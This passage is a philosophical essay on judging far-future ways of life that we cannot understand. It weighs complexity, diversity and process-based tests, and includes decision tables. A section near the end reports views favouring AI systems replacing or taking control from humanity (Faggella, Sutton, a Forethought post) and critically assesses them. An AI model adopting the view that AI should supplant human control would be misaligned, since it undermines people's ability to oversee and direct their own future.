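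Charles Bennett proposed a different measure in 1988, logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. In a summary that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints, he observes that a random sequence, a perfect crystal and a gas all seem trivial, whereas a human body and the digits of π contain evidence of a long history. A program for a million zeros is short and runs quickly. A program for random noise is long but also runs quickly, since it only copies out what it already contains. The digits of π are deep because their short program takes a long time to run. Bennett also proved that no quick process is likely to turn a shallow object into a deep one.

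Another measure, effective complexity, is the length of a short description of an object's regularities, ignoring whatever is random. It also gives noise a low score, but somebody has to decide which features are regularities and which are random.

In *Universal Ethics*, the philosopher Vidal and the computer scientist Delahaye base a whole ethics on logical depth. They want principles that any agent could adopt, including a robot or an extraterrestrial. Their principles are to preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever increases it. On this view, a painting, a science book and a city all have value because they would be hard to rebuild from scratch. This explains why losing a library seems worse than losing a warehouse of identical bricks. It would also give us a reason to respect X if X was the product of a million years of development.

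But deep things can be worthless. A planet covered in machines that calculated ever more digits of π, with nobody to read them, would keep adding depth. Vidal and Delahaye also cite Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of its transactions, as an example that links depth with intrinsic value, because its depth makes it almost impossible to forge. People value the record, though, because it shows who owns what. If everyone stopped accepting bitcoins, the record would be just as deep but almost useless.

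Deep things can also be cruel. If engineers could simulate conscious minds, a happy life of 80 years and a miserable one of the same length might take the same amount of computing, so they could be equally deep. A supporter of the measure might reply that misery usually destroys complexity, since frightened people build and invent less. That may often be true, but files on everyone that a secret police had spent centuries refining would also be very hard to rebuild.

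Logical depth also has technical problems as a measure. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that some highly organised objects have little depth, because their organisation lies in the amount of information they contain and not in the time needed to compute it. It also notes that no program can calculate logical depth in general. A visitor could estimate how deep X was, but might miss a faster way to compute it that would show it to be shallow.

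### Whether complex societies are kinder

The futurist John Smart believes that the ethics and empathy that hold a civilisation together grow as its networks become more complex. This is a factual claim about complexity, not a claim that it is good in itself. He cites histories such as Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argues that violence has declined. He also compares civilisations to organisms, which become more stable and predictable as they mature. If he is right, a visitor to a very complex civilisation could expect its members to treat one another well, whatever else it was like.

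Smart admits that there is little science to prove or disprove this. A reader of his essay asked what he meant by a network, and whether less visible harms such as inequality had replaced open violence. The reader also pointed out that Western civilisation took more than a millennium to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart answered that the fall was a disaster for a particular set of organisations but not much of one for the network. If the collapse of an empire barely counts as a setback for the network, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his theory.

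Becoming more predictable is also different from becoming good, since a tyrant can grow set in his ways and remain cruel. And the members of a network can treat each other well and outsiders terribly. The trading networks that joined Europe, Africa and the Americas in the eighteenth century were among the most complex there had ever been, and they carried millions of enslaved people. To find out whether complexity makes societies kinder, we would have to judge their kindness separately from their complexity. That is difficult with past societies and may be impossible with X's practitioners.

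Smart's theory also conflicts with the use of size as a measure. He expects advanced civilisations to move into ever smaller and denser spaces instead of spreading across the galaxies. Judging civilisations by size would therefore give the lowest rank to the ones Smart thinks are the most ethical.

### Defining good as uncomputability

In *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, Baek (2018) defines good as uncomputability. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Baek thinks human freedom is similar, because we can step back from our own thoughts and question them, so no procedure can predict what we will do. In Baek's view, a good action is a free one, and a bad action treats a free person as predictable, as racists do when they reduce someone to a stereotype.

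Baek concludes that a procedure can establish that an action is bad, but no procedure can establish that one is good. Loving a child can't be reduced to a set of steps the way buying a friend a birthday present can. On this view, we couldn't hold X's obscurity against it, because nobody can prove that any action is good, even in an ordinary friendship.

The mathematics doesn't support this. Turing's theorem, and a more general one by Henry Rice that Baek relies on, show that no single procedure works for all programs. They don't rule out proving things about a particular program or, by the same reasoning, a particular action. Baek's two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. A procedure that correctly sorted every action into "bad" and "not bad" would also identify all the good ones, unless some actions were neither.

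Baek then equates creating uncomputability with creating information, and treats information as equivalent to entropy, a physical measure of disorder. Entropy will be greatest at the heat death of the universe, when nobody can be alive. Baek accepts that following our moral principles leads to heat death, and writes, "We want the Universe to end." This makes random noise the ideal again, and it conflicts with the theory's initial praise of freedom, since nobody would be alive to be free.

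Hector Zenil is more cautious. He thinks uncomputable ethical frameworks are desirable on the largest scale because they leave meaning open-ended, but he wants more constrained versions to guide people in the shorter term. He also thinks AI systems should adopt only a framework that humans are willing to adopt.

### Diversity

Ecologists often measure the diversity of a forest or a reef with the Shannon index, which comes from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the population that belongs to kind *i* and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is higher when there are more kinds and when their shares are more equal. If there are *n* equally common kinds, it equals ln *n*, so a world of four equally common cultures scores 1.39. If one culture grew to 97 per cent of the population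 and the others shrank to 1 per cent each, the score would fall to 0.17.

Suppose a paperclipper fills its universe with 10,000 equally common kinds of paperclip. The index for that universe is 9.21, far higher than for the four cultures. Counting all paperclips as one kind of thing would lower the index, but only because we had changed the categories.

| World | What counts as a kind | Shannon index |
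|---|---|---|
| Four equally common cultures | Each culture | 1.39 |
| The same world, with 8 billion people | Each person | 22.80 |
| 10,000 equally common designs of paperclip | Each design | 9.21 |
| The same paperclips | Each type of tool | 0 |

Either world can score higher, depending on what we count. The index also ignores how different the kinds are. Ecologists have other measures that account for this, for example by using the time since two species shared an ancestor, which doesn't depend on which species they like. But X and music have no family tree from which we could measure the distance between them, and we could hardly estimate it ourselves without understanding X.

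Sandberg values diversity highly but agrees that we lack a good way to measure it. He told Hear This Idea that an ecosystem of many different species is good even if nobody ever sees it and nothing in it is conscious. He asks whether we would want a trillion English villages like those in the Cotswolds, where everyone drinks tea and watches cricket. Each would be pleasant, but after a while another would seem to add very little. He also hopes that a varied world would keep producing new kinds of value, as he thinks the universe has done before.

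In an interview by Laurenson (2020), *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity*, he says he wants a future like a coral reef, with many kinds of posthuman, some as big as whales and others as small as worms, competing and living in odd partnerships. He mentions a David Zindell novel in which some people turn themselves into Neanderthals to live close to nature, while others have become moon-sized computers that compose strange poetry. He dreads a future stuck for ever in a uniform, painful or bad state. He also imagines that some later being might have "Consciousness Prime", the thing that makes life worth living, and might pity us for lacking it.

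Sandberg acknowledges that a reef also has moray eels. He doesn't expect such a future to avoid suffering but thinks it would be worth it anyway, while some of his friends think we should try to fix the problem. The Shannon index can't settle their disagreement because it doesn't measure suffering. A world with ten equally common ways of life scores 2.30. Adding an eleventh, equally common, whose members live in constant agony raises the score to 2.40. Few people regret the eradication of smallpox, even though it reduced the variety of human diseases.

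Sandberg doesn't judge the future by variety alone, since he also fears a painful future. But to say that a varied future is worth its suffering, he has to weigh variety against suffering, and the eels' prey might weigh them differently. It is also harder to accept suffering for the sake of variety when we can't tell what the variety consists of, whereas we can at least see what is beautiful about a reef.

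### Choosing what to count

We could try to repair these measures by counting only growth in worthwhile lives, only depth without cruelty, or only differences that matter. But we would have to decide which lives are worthwhile and which differences matter based on goods and evils we already understand.

Vidal and Delahaye did something like this when they chose logical depth. They rejected a measure based on the flow of energy through an object, partly because it would give a painting a complexity of zero. They rejected another, based on the energy needed to make something, because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to make but is not especially complex. They also expect a universal ethics to justify values that human societies share, such as friendship and honesty. They acknowledge that logical depth contains two values, a preference for short explanations and a preference for things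 that took a long time to make. These are reasonable ways to choose a measure. But if something turned out to have little logical depth, we wouldn't know whether it was worthless or the measure was wrong, as the energy-flow measure was about paintings.

Someone might answer that thermometers also began with human judgement. People trusted the first ones because they roughly agreed with what people could feel. Scientists now use thermometers to measure temperatures that no one could survive. Perhaps a measure of value could similarly start from human goods and eventually let us assess X.

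Scientists could trust thermometers at extreme temperatures because instruments that worked on different principles gave similar readings, and because physicists worked out what heat is. Growth, complexity and diversity don't agree as measures of value even in familiar cases. A conquering empire may grow while reducing the world's diversity by destroying the cultures around it. Even measures of complexity disagree with each other, since Kolmogorov's ranks static above Bach and Bennett's ranks it far below. Philosophers also haven't agreed on what value is, so no agreed theory explains why any of these quantities would still indicate value in a world very unlike ours.

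### Rough evidence and open options

A more modest defence is that the measures give us some evidence about a future without defining what makes it good. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, take this approach to advanced alien civilisations. They assume that more resources help with nearly every goal, whether happiness, knowledge or something else. They therefore use the capacity to process and store information as a measure of a civilisation's potential to create value, without assuming that information is what the civilisation ultimately wants.

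A good civilisation would plausibly benefit from more resources, but so would an AI that only wanted to make paperclips. Suppose, as an invented example, that a civilisation is equally likely to be excellent or worthless, and that 90 per cent of excellent civilisations and 80 per cent of worthless ones would score highly on growth, complexity and diversity. A high score then raises the probability that it is excellent from 50 to only about 53 per cent, while a low score reduces it to about 33 per cent. If most ambitious civilisations score highly whatever they want, these measures will be better at identifying barren futures than good ones.

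Even a low score can mislead. A computer must use a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit of information, and this minimum falls with the temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, because the universe is cooling, the same energy could eventually support up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computing as it does today. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might gather its resources and then sleep for hundreds of billions of years or more. A visitor during that time would find no growth and almost no activity, even though the civilisation had nearly all of its potential left.

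Growth and diversity might also be worth having because they keep options open. People who are unsure what is valuable could pursue several answers at once. In Sandberg's example, one group wants to fill the universe with the happiest mind anyone has found, that of a mouse discovering a piece of cheese. Another group wants pleasant villages, and a third wants vast minds thinking deep thoughts. Each group could have its own clusters of galaxies, which the expansion of the universe would eventually carry too far apart for the groups to interfere with one another.

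Suppose the three groups' theories are equally likely to be right, and only the resources spent on the right one produce value. If value is proportional to resources, an equal split guarantees a third of the maximum, while backing one theory gives a one-in-three chance of the maximum. The average is the same, but the equal split removes the risk of getting nothing. If value rises with the square root of resources, so that each extra village adds less than the last, an equal split guarantees about 58 per cent of the maximum, while backing one theory yields an average of 33 per cent.

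The calculation assumes that a mistaken project only wastes resources. But if one group's ideal would be torture for the beings living in it, giving that group its own galaxies would guarantee a catastrophe that might otherwise be avoidable. We also couldn't set galaxies aside for X, because nobody can yet describe it. At most, we could leave some resources uncommitted so that people who later discovered X could pursue it. But a paperclipper could use those resources just as well, so the value of leaving them uncommitted depends on who will control them and how they will decide what to do.

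## Judging a future by how it came about

Under the process test, we judge a future by how it came about rather than by whether we can understand it. Similarly, a patient who knows no chemistry may trust a new drug because researchers tested it on thousands of people and a regulator checked their results. Someone applying the test to a future practice would ask why people first took it up, whether anybody argued against it, and what happened to those who didn't like it.

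John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) separates two reasons a good process might matter. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty, but even a careful one can reach the wrong verdict, because the defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the trial. Gambling has no independent standard for the right outcome, so if people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever each of them ends up with is fair. If a far-future civilisation is like a verdict, a good history is only evidence that it is good, but if it is like the gamblers' winnings, a good history is enough to make it good.

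The comparison with gambling works better for fairness than for goodness. Someone who loses her home in a fair bet has no complaint against the winner, but her life is still going badly. People might also adopt X freely and fairly and be worse off for it. So the process test is more plausible as a source of evidence, whose strength depends on how reliably the process leads to good results.

### Deferring to minds that know more

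Carlsmith describes an extreme case of careful inquiry. People copy human brains onto computers and enlarge the copies until each fills a 50-storey building. Perhaps ten million of these minds work together for 1,000 years, trying to understand everything humans have ever tried to understand, in art and literature as well as physics. They would clearly know more than we do, but we could defer to them in two ways.

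In what Carlsmith calls concrete deference, we keep our own questions and expect the later minds to answer them. They could tell us which drugs cure cancer, how babies learn, and perhaps which animals are conscious. In sublime deference, we expect them to ask questions that we can't form, as a mouse can't wonder about dark matter. Some of our questions might also disappear. People in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected exorcism, but most of us no longer think in those terms.

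Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both ways, and suspects that later minds will replace many of our philosophical questions instead of answering them. But he warns against neglecting concrete deference because the sublime kind sounds humbler. We already know a great deal, and later discoveries won't overturn all of it. For example, cavemen were right that rocks exist, even though we now understand rocks much better than they did.

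The exorcism example supports this warning. A mother in 1500 whose son had seizures might have wanted a better exorcist. A modern doctor would reject her theory but agree that the seizures were bad for the boy. Similarly, X's practitioners might persuade us that our ideas about friendship or freedom were confused. But if they told us, for reasons we couldn't follow, that a child's agony was no longer bad, we would have more reason to doubt them than ourselves.

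We could learn a lot about X through concrete deference. We could ask the later minds whether the practitioners were conscious, whether any of them were suffering, and whether someone who gave up X could still live comfortably, and we would understand the answers. We would need sublime deference only for the claim that X is better than everything we know. Carlsmith also stipulates that his minds are trying to find the truth. A paperclipper in a 50-storey building might know as much about cancer as they do, but we wouldn't ask it what is worth doing.

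### Two videos that look equally senseless

In the note *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, kh uses the process test to argue that we should prefer the galaxy-beings' world to the one in which alien AI systems have replaced everyone, even if videos from both look equally senseless.

The longer a civilisation develops, the more thought it takes to see whether things are going well there, so a quick verdict of "meaningless nonsense" is weak evidence. But we do know something about how each world came about. In the human world, people made decisions guided by their own developing culture, laws and sense of what matters. They kept track of what was worthwhile, thought of new worthwhile things and did them. According to kh, we care about this partly for its own sake, but mostly because relying on our own sense of what matters will get things right,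 or at least more right than the alternatives. If things go well, we should therefore expect the human world to contain many excellent things that we can't recognise, and the alien world to contain a lot of worthless nonsense.

The argument can hold even if the videos look the same. Suppose that before watching them, we gave the human world a 60 per cent chance of being good and the alien world a 5 per cent chance. If each would look senseless to us whether or not it was good, watching the videos shouldn't change either figure.

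kh also compares civilisations to species. A modern species usually has more in common with its own ancestors than with distantly related species that lived alongside them. Whales show why a video might mislead us about this. A whale looks more like a shark than like the four-legged land mammal from which it descends, but it breathes air, has warm blood and feeds its young on milk, as that mammal did. X might likewise have inherited more from us than a viewer could see. But descent can also remove almost everything. *Sacculina*, a parasite of crabs, descends from barnacles, yet the adult female has no legs, shell or gut, and consists largely of threads that spread through the crab's body. Zoologists recognised her relatives only by studying her larvae.

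The main weakness of the argument is that an alien could make it too. The alien would expect to find hidden worth in its own descendants' world and nonsense in our descendants' world. On an attitude-dependent theory, both of us could be right by our own standards, but kh doesn't want the argument to rest on relativism. On an attitude-independent theory, we need a reason to think that humans are better than aliens at finding out what is good, and kh gives little beyond the expectation that they are. The argument is more convincing against a future that nobody has steered, because people who try to find out what is worthwhile are more likely to succeed than a process without that aim.

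kh also suspects that the videos make us care less than we really do. A woman may badly want a family and still feel little when someone asks her whether the universe should contain a being who has one. If we imagined living in the distant world instead of watching it from outside, we might care about it more. This could explain some of our indifference to X. But living inside a way of life can also make it seem more important than it is, as anyone who has worked in a small office knows.

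### Whether careful people would agree

As conceded in the note, people who reflect separately may find each other's worlds empty or silly, which is a difficulty for the process test. kh thinks a solitary thinker would probably find the galaxy-beings' world empty even if she came to understand it quite well, so the disagreement wouldn't be due only to a lack of understanding.

Suppose ten copies of the same woman reflect separately for a million years, and each then declares that her own world is profound and the other nine are empty. At most one of them can be right about everything, so at least nine of these long, careful reflections ended in some mistake.

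The mistakes may not be serious, though. kh compares the copies to a child who could become a mathematician, a philosopher, an engineer or a composer, and who would think the other paths much worse whichever one they took. We wouldn't conclude that three of the four careers were worthless. If the copies are like this, each could be right about her own world and wrong only about the others. We would then have more reason to trust people's praise for a life they had grown into than their contempt for lives they hadn't. This would count in favour of X if its practitioners had come to it through something like an education rather than something like an addiction.

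kh thinks people should grow up together instead of reflecting alone, since our ordinary values already develop in company. That might prevent many disagreements, but it would also make the remaining agreement less informative. Ten witnesses who have compared their stories before a trial may be worth little more than one.

Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that even in fairly favourable conditions, we shouldn't expect most people with power to come to hold the right view of what makes a future good and act on it.

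People who disagree about ethics now largely agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a desire theorist, for example, both want people to be healthy. But with far more advanced technology, the hedonist might want to turn life into continuous bliss, while the desire theorist might object that the blissful beings had hardly any desires left to satisfy. Some present agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

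People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and the essay suggests that reflection may be at least partly a random walk. If two people start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres, they will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles they may end up very far apart.

How far apart the walkers end up depends greatly on whether anything pulls them back together. If they take steps of equal length in random directions, they will typically be about 14 steps apart after 100 steps and about 141 after 10,000. If something also moves each of them 1 per cent of the way back towards a common point before each step, they will typically be no more than about 10 steps apart, however long they walk.

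If value is independent of our attitudes, the truth about it might provide this pull. But Forethought suggests that the truth might strike most people as very strange, so some would avoid learning it and others would learn it without acting on it. If there is no such truth, the pull would have to come from shared human preferences, which Forethought thinks are much too weak. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to choose among a vast range of possible experiences, including many that no human has ever had. They might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first reactions or how far they were willing to move from their present views.

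People may not want to act on the conclusions their own reflection would lead them to. A man would probably buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspected that, after countless years of ethical thought, he would spend the money differently because he could no longer justify putting her interests above a stranger's.

MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The considerations in the essay led him to raise this to between 5 and 10 per cent. The estimate is low partly because he and Moorhouse think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. The process test can use a lower standard, since a future can be good without being close to the best. Careful people who choose different futures may all choose good ones. The essay therefore gives us good reason to doubt that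 all careful people would choose X, but much less reason to doubt that X is good if some of them did.

### How reasonable steps can go wrong

Gandhi's pills showed that a person can approve of every step and still end up somewhere he would have hated at the start. A society can also go wrong without anyone's values changing. Each fishing crew that takes a little more cod may be acting sensibly, because other crews will catch whatever it leaves, but together they can wipe out the stock. Forethought warns that evolutionary forces could similarly shape the long-term future without anyone choosing it, even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view.

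Some ideas may also spread because they are hard to resist. The essay describes a hypothetical idea so persuasive that almost everyone who considers it adopts it and then cannot give it up. Adopting it might feel just like being convinced by a good argument. X could be such an idea even though nobody has forced or deceived its practitioners.

People may also adjust their standards to fit what they have already done. If they can alter their own desires, they can build a way of life first and then make themselves like it. They would then approve of it whether or not it was good, so their approval would be very weak evidence that it was.

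A history of X would be more reassuring if some communities had kept the older ways of life and could point out what the others had lost. It would also help if people had often tried X and given it up, and if separate groups had discovered it independently. Some practitioners still listen to Bach, which suggests that they haven't lost every older standard, but we don't know whether anyone has ever left X, or whether those who did were glad.

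Applying the process test also requires some comprehension. If X took a million years to develop and we could follow only the debates of the first 500 years, we would understand 0.05 per cent of its history. For the rest, we would have to look for outward signs of a good process, such as published objections and people changing their minds. A visitor who speaks no Portuguese can see that the parliament in Lisbon debates and votes, but she can't tell whether the arguments are any good.

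### The dispute over AI successors

Some people in the technology industry hope that AI will eventually take over from humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such an AI a worthy successor. A report on a symposium he held on the subject, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, quotes him defining it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself".

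Faggella held another symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Faggella compared consciousness and moral value to a flame, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, creating kinds of bliss and moral value we could never dream of, he asked, shouldn't we let it? A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he wouldn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

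In his question, Faggella assumes that AI systems could carry the flame. They might instead build an enormous civilisation that looked just as busy from outside but in which nobody experienced anything. The researcher appeals to how the successors came about, but learning from someone's writing is a weak connection, and it doesn't by itself make the learner an heir.

Computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, compares AI systems to children. In a newspaper essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. Most parents would not. But parents know that their children have feelings, and they have seen other people's children grow up to care about their families. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems that might replace us.

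The post *Why I am not a successionist* states a preference for our own descendants spreading over the planets, even if an AI civilisation would contain more value by some objective measure. It compares gradual evolution from our ape ancestors with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees can object that the new world has no place for them or their descendants, even though they can't call it worthless, since the llamas are good.

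If people gradually merge with AI, descent might turn into replacement without any clear point at which one became the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that merging could involve rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it would be unclear in what sense it was still the same person's brain. The human part might also stop being useful. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but the grandmasters no longer add anything.

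Samuel argues, against Faggella's cosmic standpoint, that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. But if the successors were conscious, their lives could have value to them too, so her principle doesn't settle whose lives should count. A critical post, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that successionist views appeal to people in AI because they relieve the discomfort of doing work that may be dangerous and let them feel like heroes. This may explain why some people hold the views, but it doesn't show that the views are false. The preference for our own descendants also has an unflattering explanation, since natural selection favoured it.

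A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines someone in the future who knows an AI system well, finds it compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and lets it continue as her descendant instead of having biological children. Long acquaintance is better evidence of character than a score for complexity. But it reveals only qualities that a human can recognise, so it could support trust in a successor whose goodness we partly understood. The AI system might also have learned to seem compassionate because people like compassionate companions.

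A newsletter post from Forethought defends handing control to AI systems that pursue what is really good, even if the result seems alien to us. It argues that human values will change greatly over long periods in any case, and that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we reflected ideally. These are fair replies to someone who objects only that the result is strange, but they leave open how we could tell whether an AI system is pursuing the good.

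Others object that nobody has agreed to any such transfer of power. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would first decide whether to build AI that could replace people. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denies wanting to surrender human free will to AI and says legitimate democratic processes should govern it.

Neither side has offered evidence about the worth of a successor we couldn't understand. Faggella describes what such a successor might achieve, while his critics mostly defend our claim to a future of our own or object to how the change would happen. A critic could therefore accept that the successor would be excellent and still oppose it. That position matches the practical reading of the comprehensibility requirement, except that the objection isn't about comprehension.

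### A choice between a familiar future and an opaque one

Suppose we had to choose between two futures. One is familiar, and we value it at 1. The other is devoted to X, and is worth 100 if X is good and 0 if X is merely empty. If *p* is the probability that X is good, the expected value of the second future is 100*p*. This is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above 1 per cent, so even a small chance that X is good would justify choosing the second future.

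But a failed X might be terrible. If its value were −100, the expected value of choosing X would be 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, which is greater than 1 only when *p* is above 50.5 per cent. More generally, if failure is worth −*L*, the break-even probability is (1 + *L*)/(100 + *L*).

| Value of a failed X | Probability of success needed to justify choosing X |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −10 | 10% |
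| −100 | 50.5% |
| −1,000 | 91% |

Someone who thought X had a 20 per cent chance of being good should therefore choose it if failure would be worth −10, but not if it would be worth −100. Raising the stakes equally on both sides wouldn't make a 20 per cent chance enough. If success were worth 10,000 and failure −10,000, X would still need a slightly better than even chance of being good.

Evidence of how X came about could affect both *p* and *L*. If many people had tried X and decided to stay, we might think it more likely to be good. If they could leave whenever they wanted, we might also expect the worst outcomes to be less severe. But the table is useful only if we can say what its numbers measure.

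In the standard theory of choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, the numbers represent a person's preferences between gambles. If she gives 0 to an empty future, 1 to the familiar one and 100 to a good X, she is indifferent between getting the familiar future for certain and taking a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a good X and a 99 per cent chance of emptiness. But we wanted to use the number to decide whether to take such a gamble. Someone who knew what X was like could work out the number from her preferences. We can't, because we don't know what we would be getting.

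We could ask X's practitioners for a rating, but their scale might not match ours. Suppose we rate our way of life 100 and theirs 1, and they rate theirs 100 and ours 1. Each way of life then averages 50.5. If they used a scale ten times as large, they would rate theirs 1,000 and ours 10. Their preferences would be the same, but the averages would be 500.5 for theirs and 55 for ours. We can't determine from the ratings alone which scale to use.

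A hedonist might say there is a common scale, because X and Bach both produce pleasure, which we could in principle measure. Someone who thinks there are several kinds of final value may doubt this. A woman might be unable to choose between becoming a vet and becoming a violinist, and still be unable to choose if the vet's salary rose by a hundred pounds. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money should have settled the matter. Some philosophers conclude that neither career is better and that they aren't equal. If Bach and X are related in the same way, there may be no exact probability at which X becomes worth the risk.

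### Waiting until we know more

We might avoid the need for a common scale by delaying the choice. Suppose people could continue with the familiar future, keep X available, and eventually find out which was better. If X turned out to be better, they would choose it, and if not, they would stay as they were. Apart from anything lost by waiting, they would do at least as well as people who had committed to either future at the start. We can conclude this without knowing how much better one future is than the other, or how likely X is to be good.

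But waiting has risks. People who would have enjoyed X may die before anyone discovers it, and a disaster may end the familiar future in the meantime. To decide whether these risks are worth taking, we may again need to compare the value of X with the value of what we have. Waiting is easiest to justify when we would lose little by it and when a premature commitment would be irreversible.

People could also close off options by holding too tightly to a familiar future. Forethought lists early lock-in, where present decisions prevent later generations from reaching a much better future, among the main obstacles to a good outcome. A government that permanently enforced today's values would rule out X as surely as extinction would. kh thinks a universe full of happy present-day humans is very unlikely, and much worse than one where humanity has developed in many strange directions.

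Those who eventually choose must also be able to judge well. kh would like humans to keep growing more intelligent for a very long time, perhaps for ever, and to direct the future "from inside human life" instead of building separate AI systems to design it for them. This would give people time to notice mistakes, but as with enhancement in stages, growth could change their standards before they reached a decision.

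People who still disagreed might divide the universe between them, as Sandberg imagines. The Forethought newsletter post suggests a deal in which present human values govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The two sides could make such a deal without agreeing on how many familiar lives one life of X is worth. But someone who suspected that X involved hidden suffering would want to inspect it before accepting the deal.
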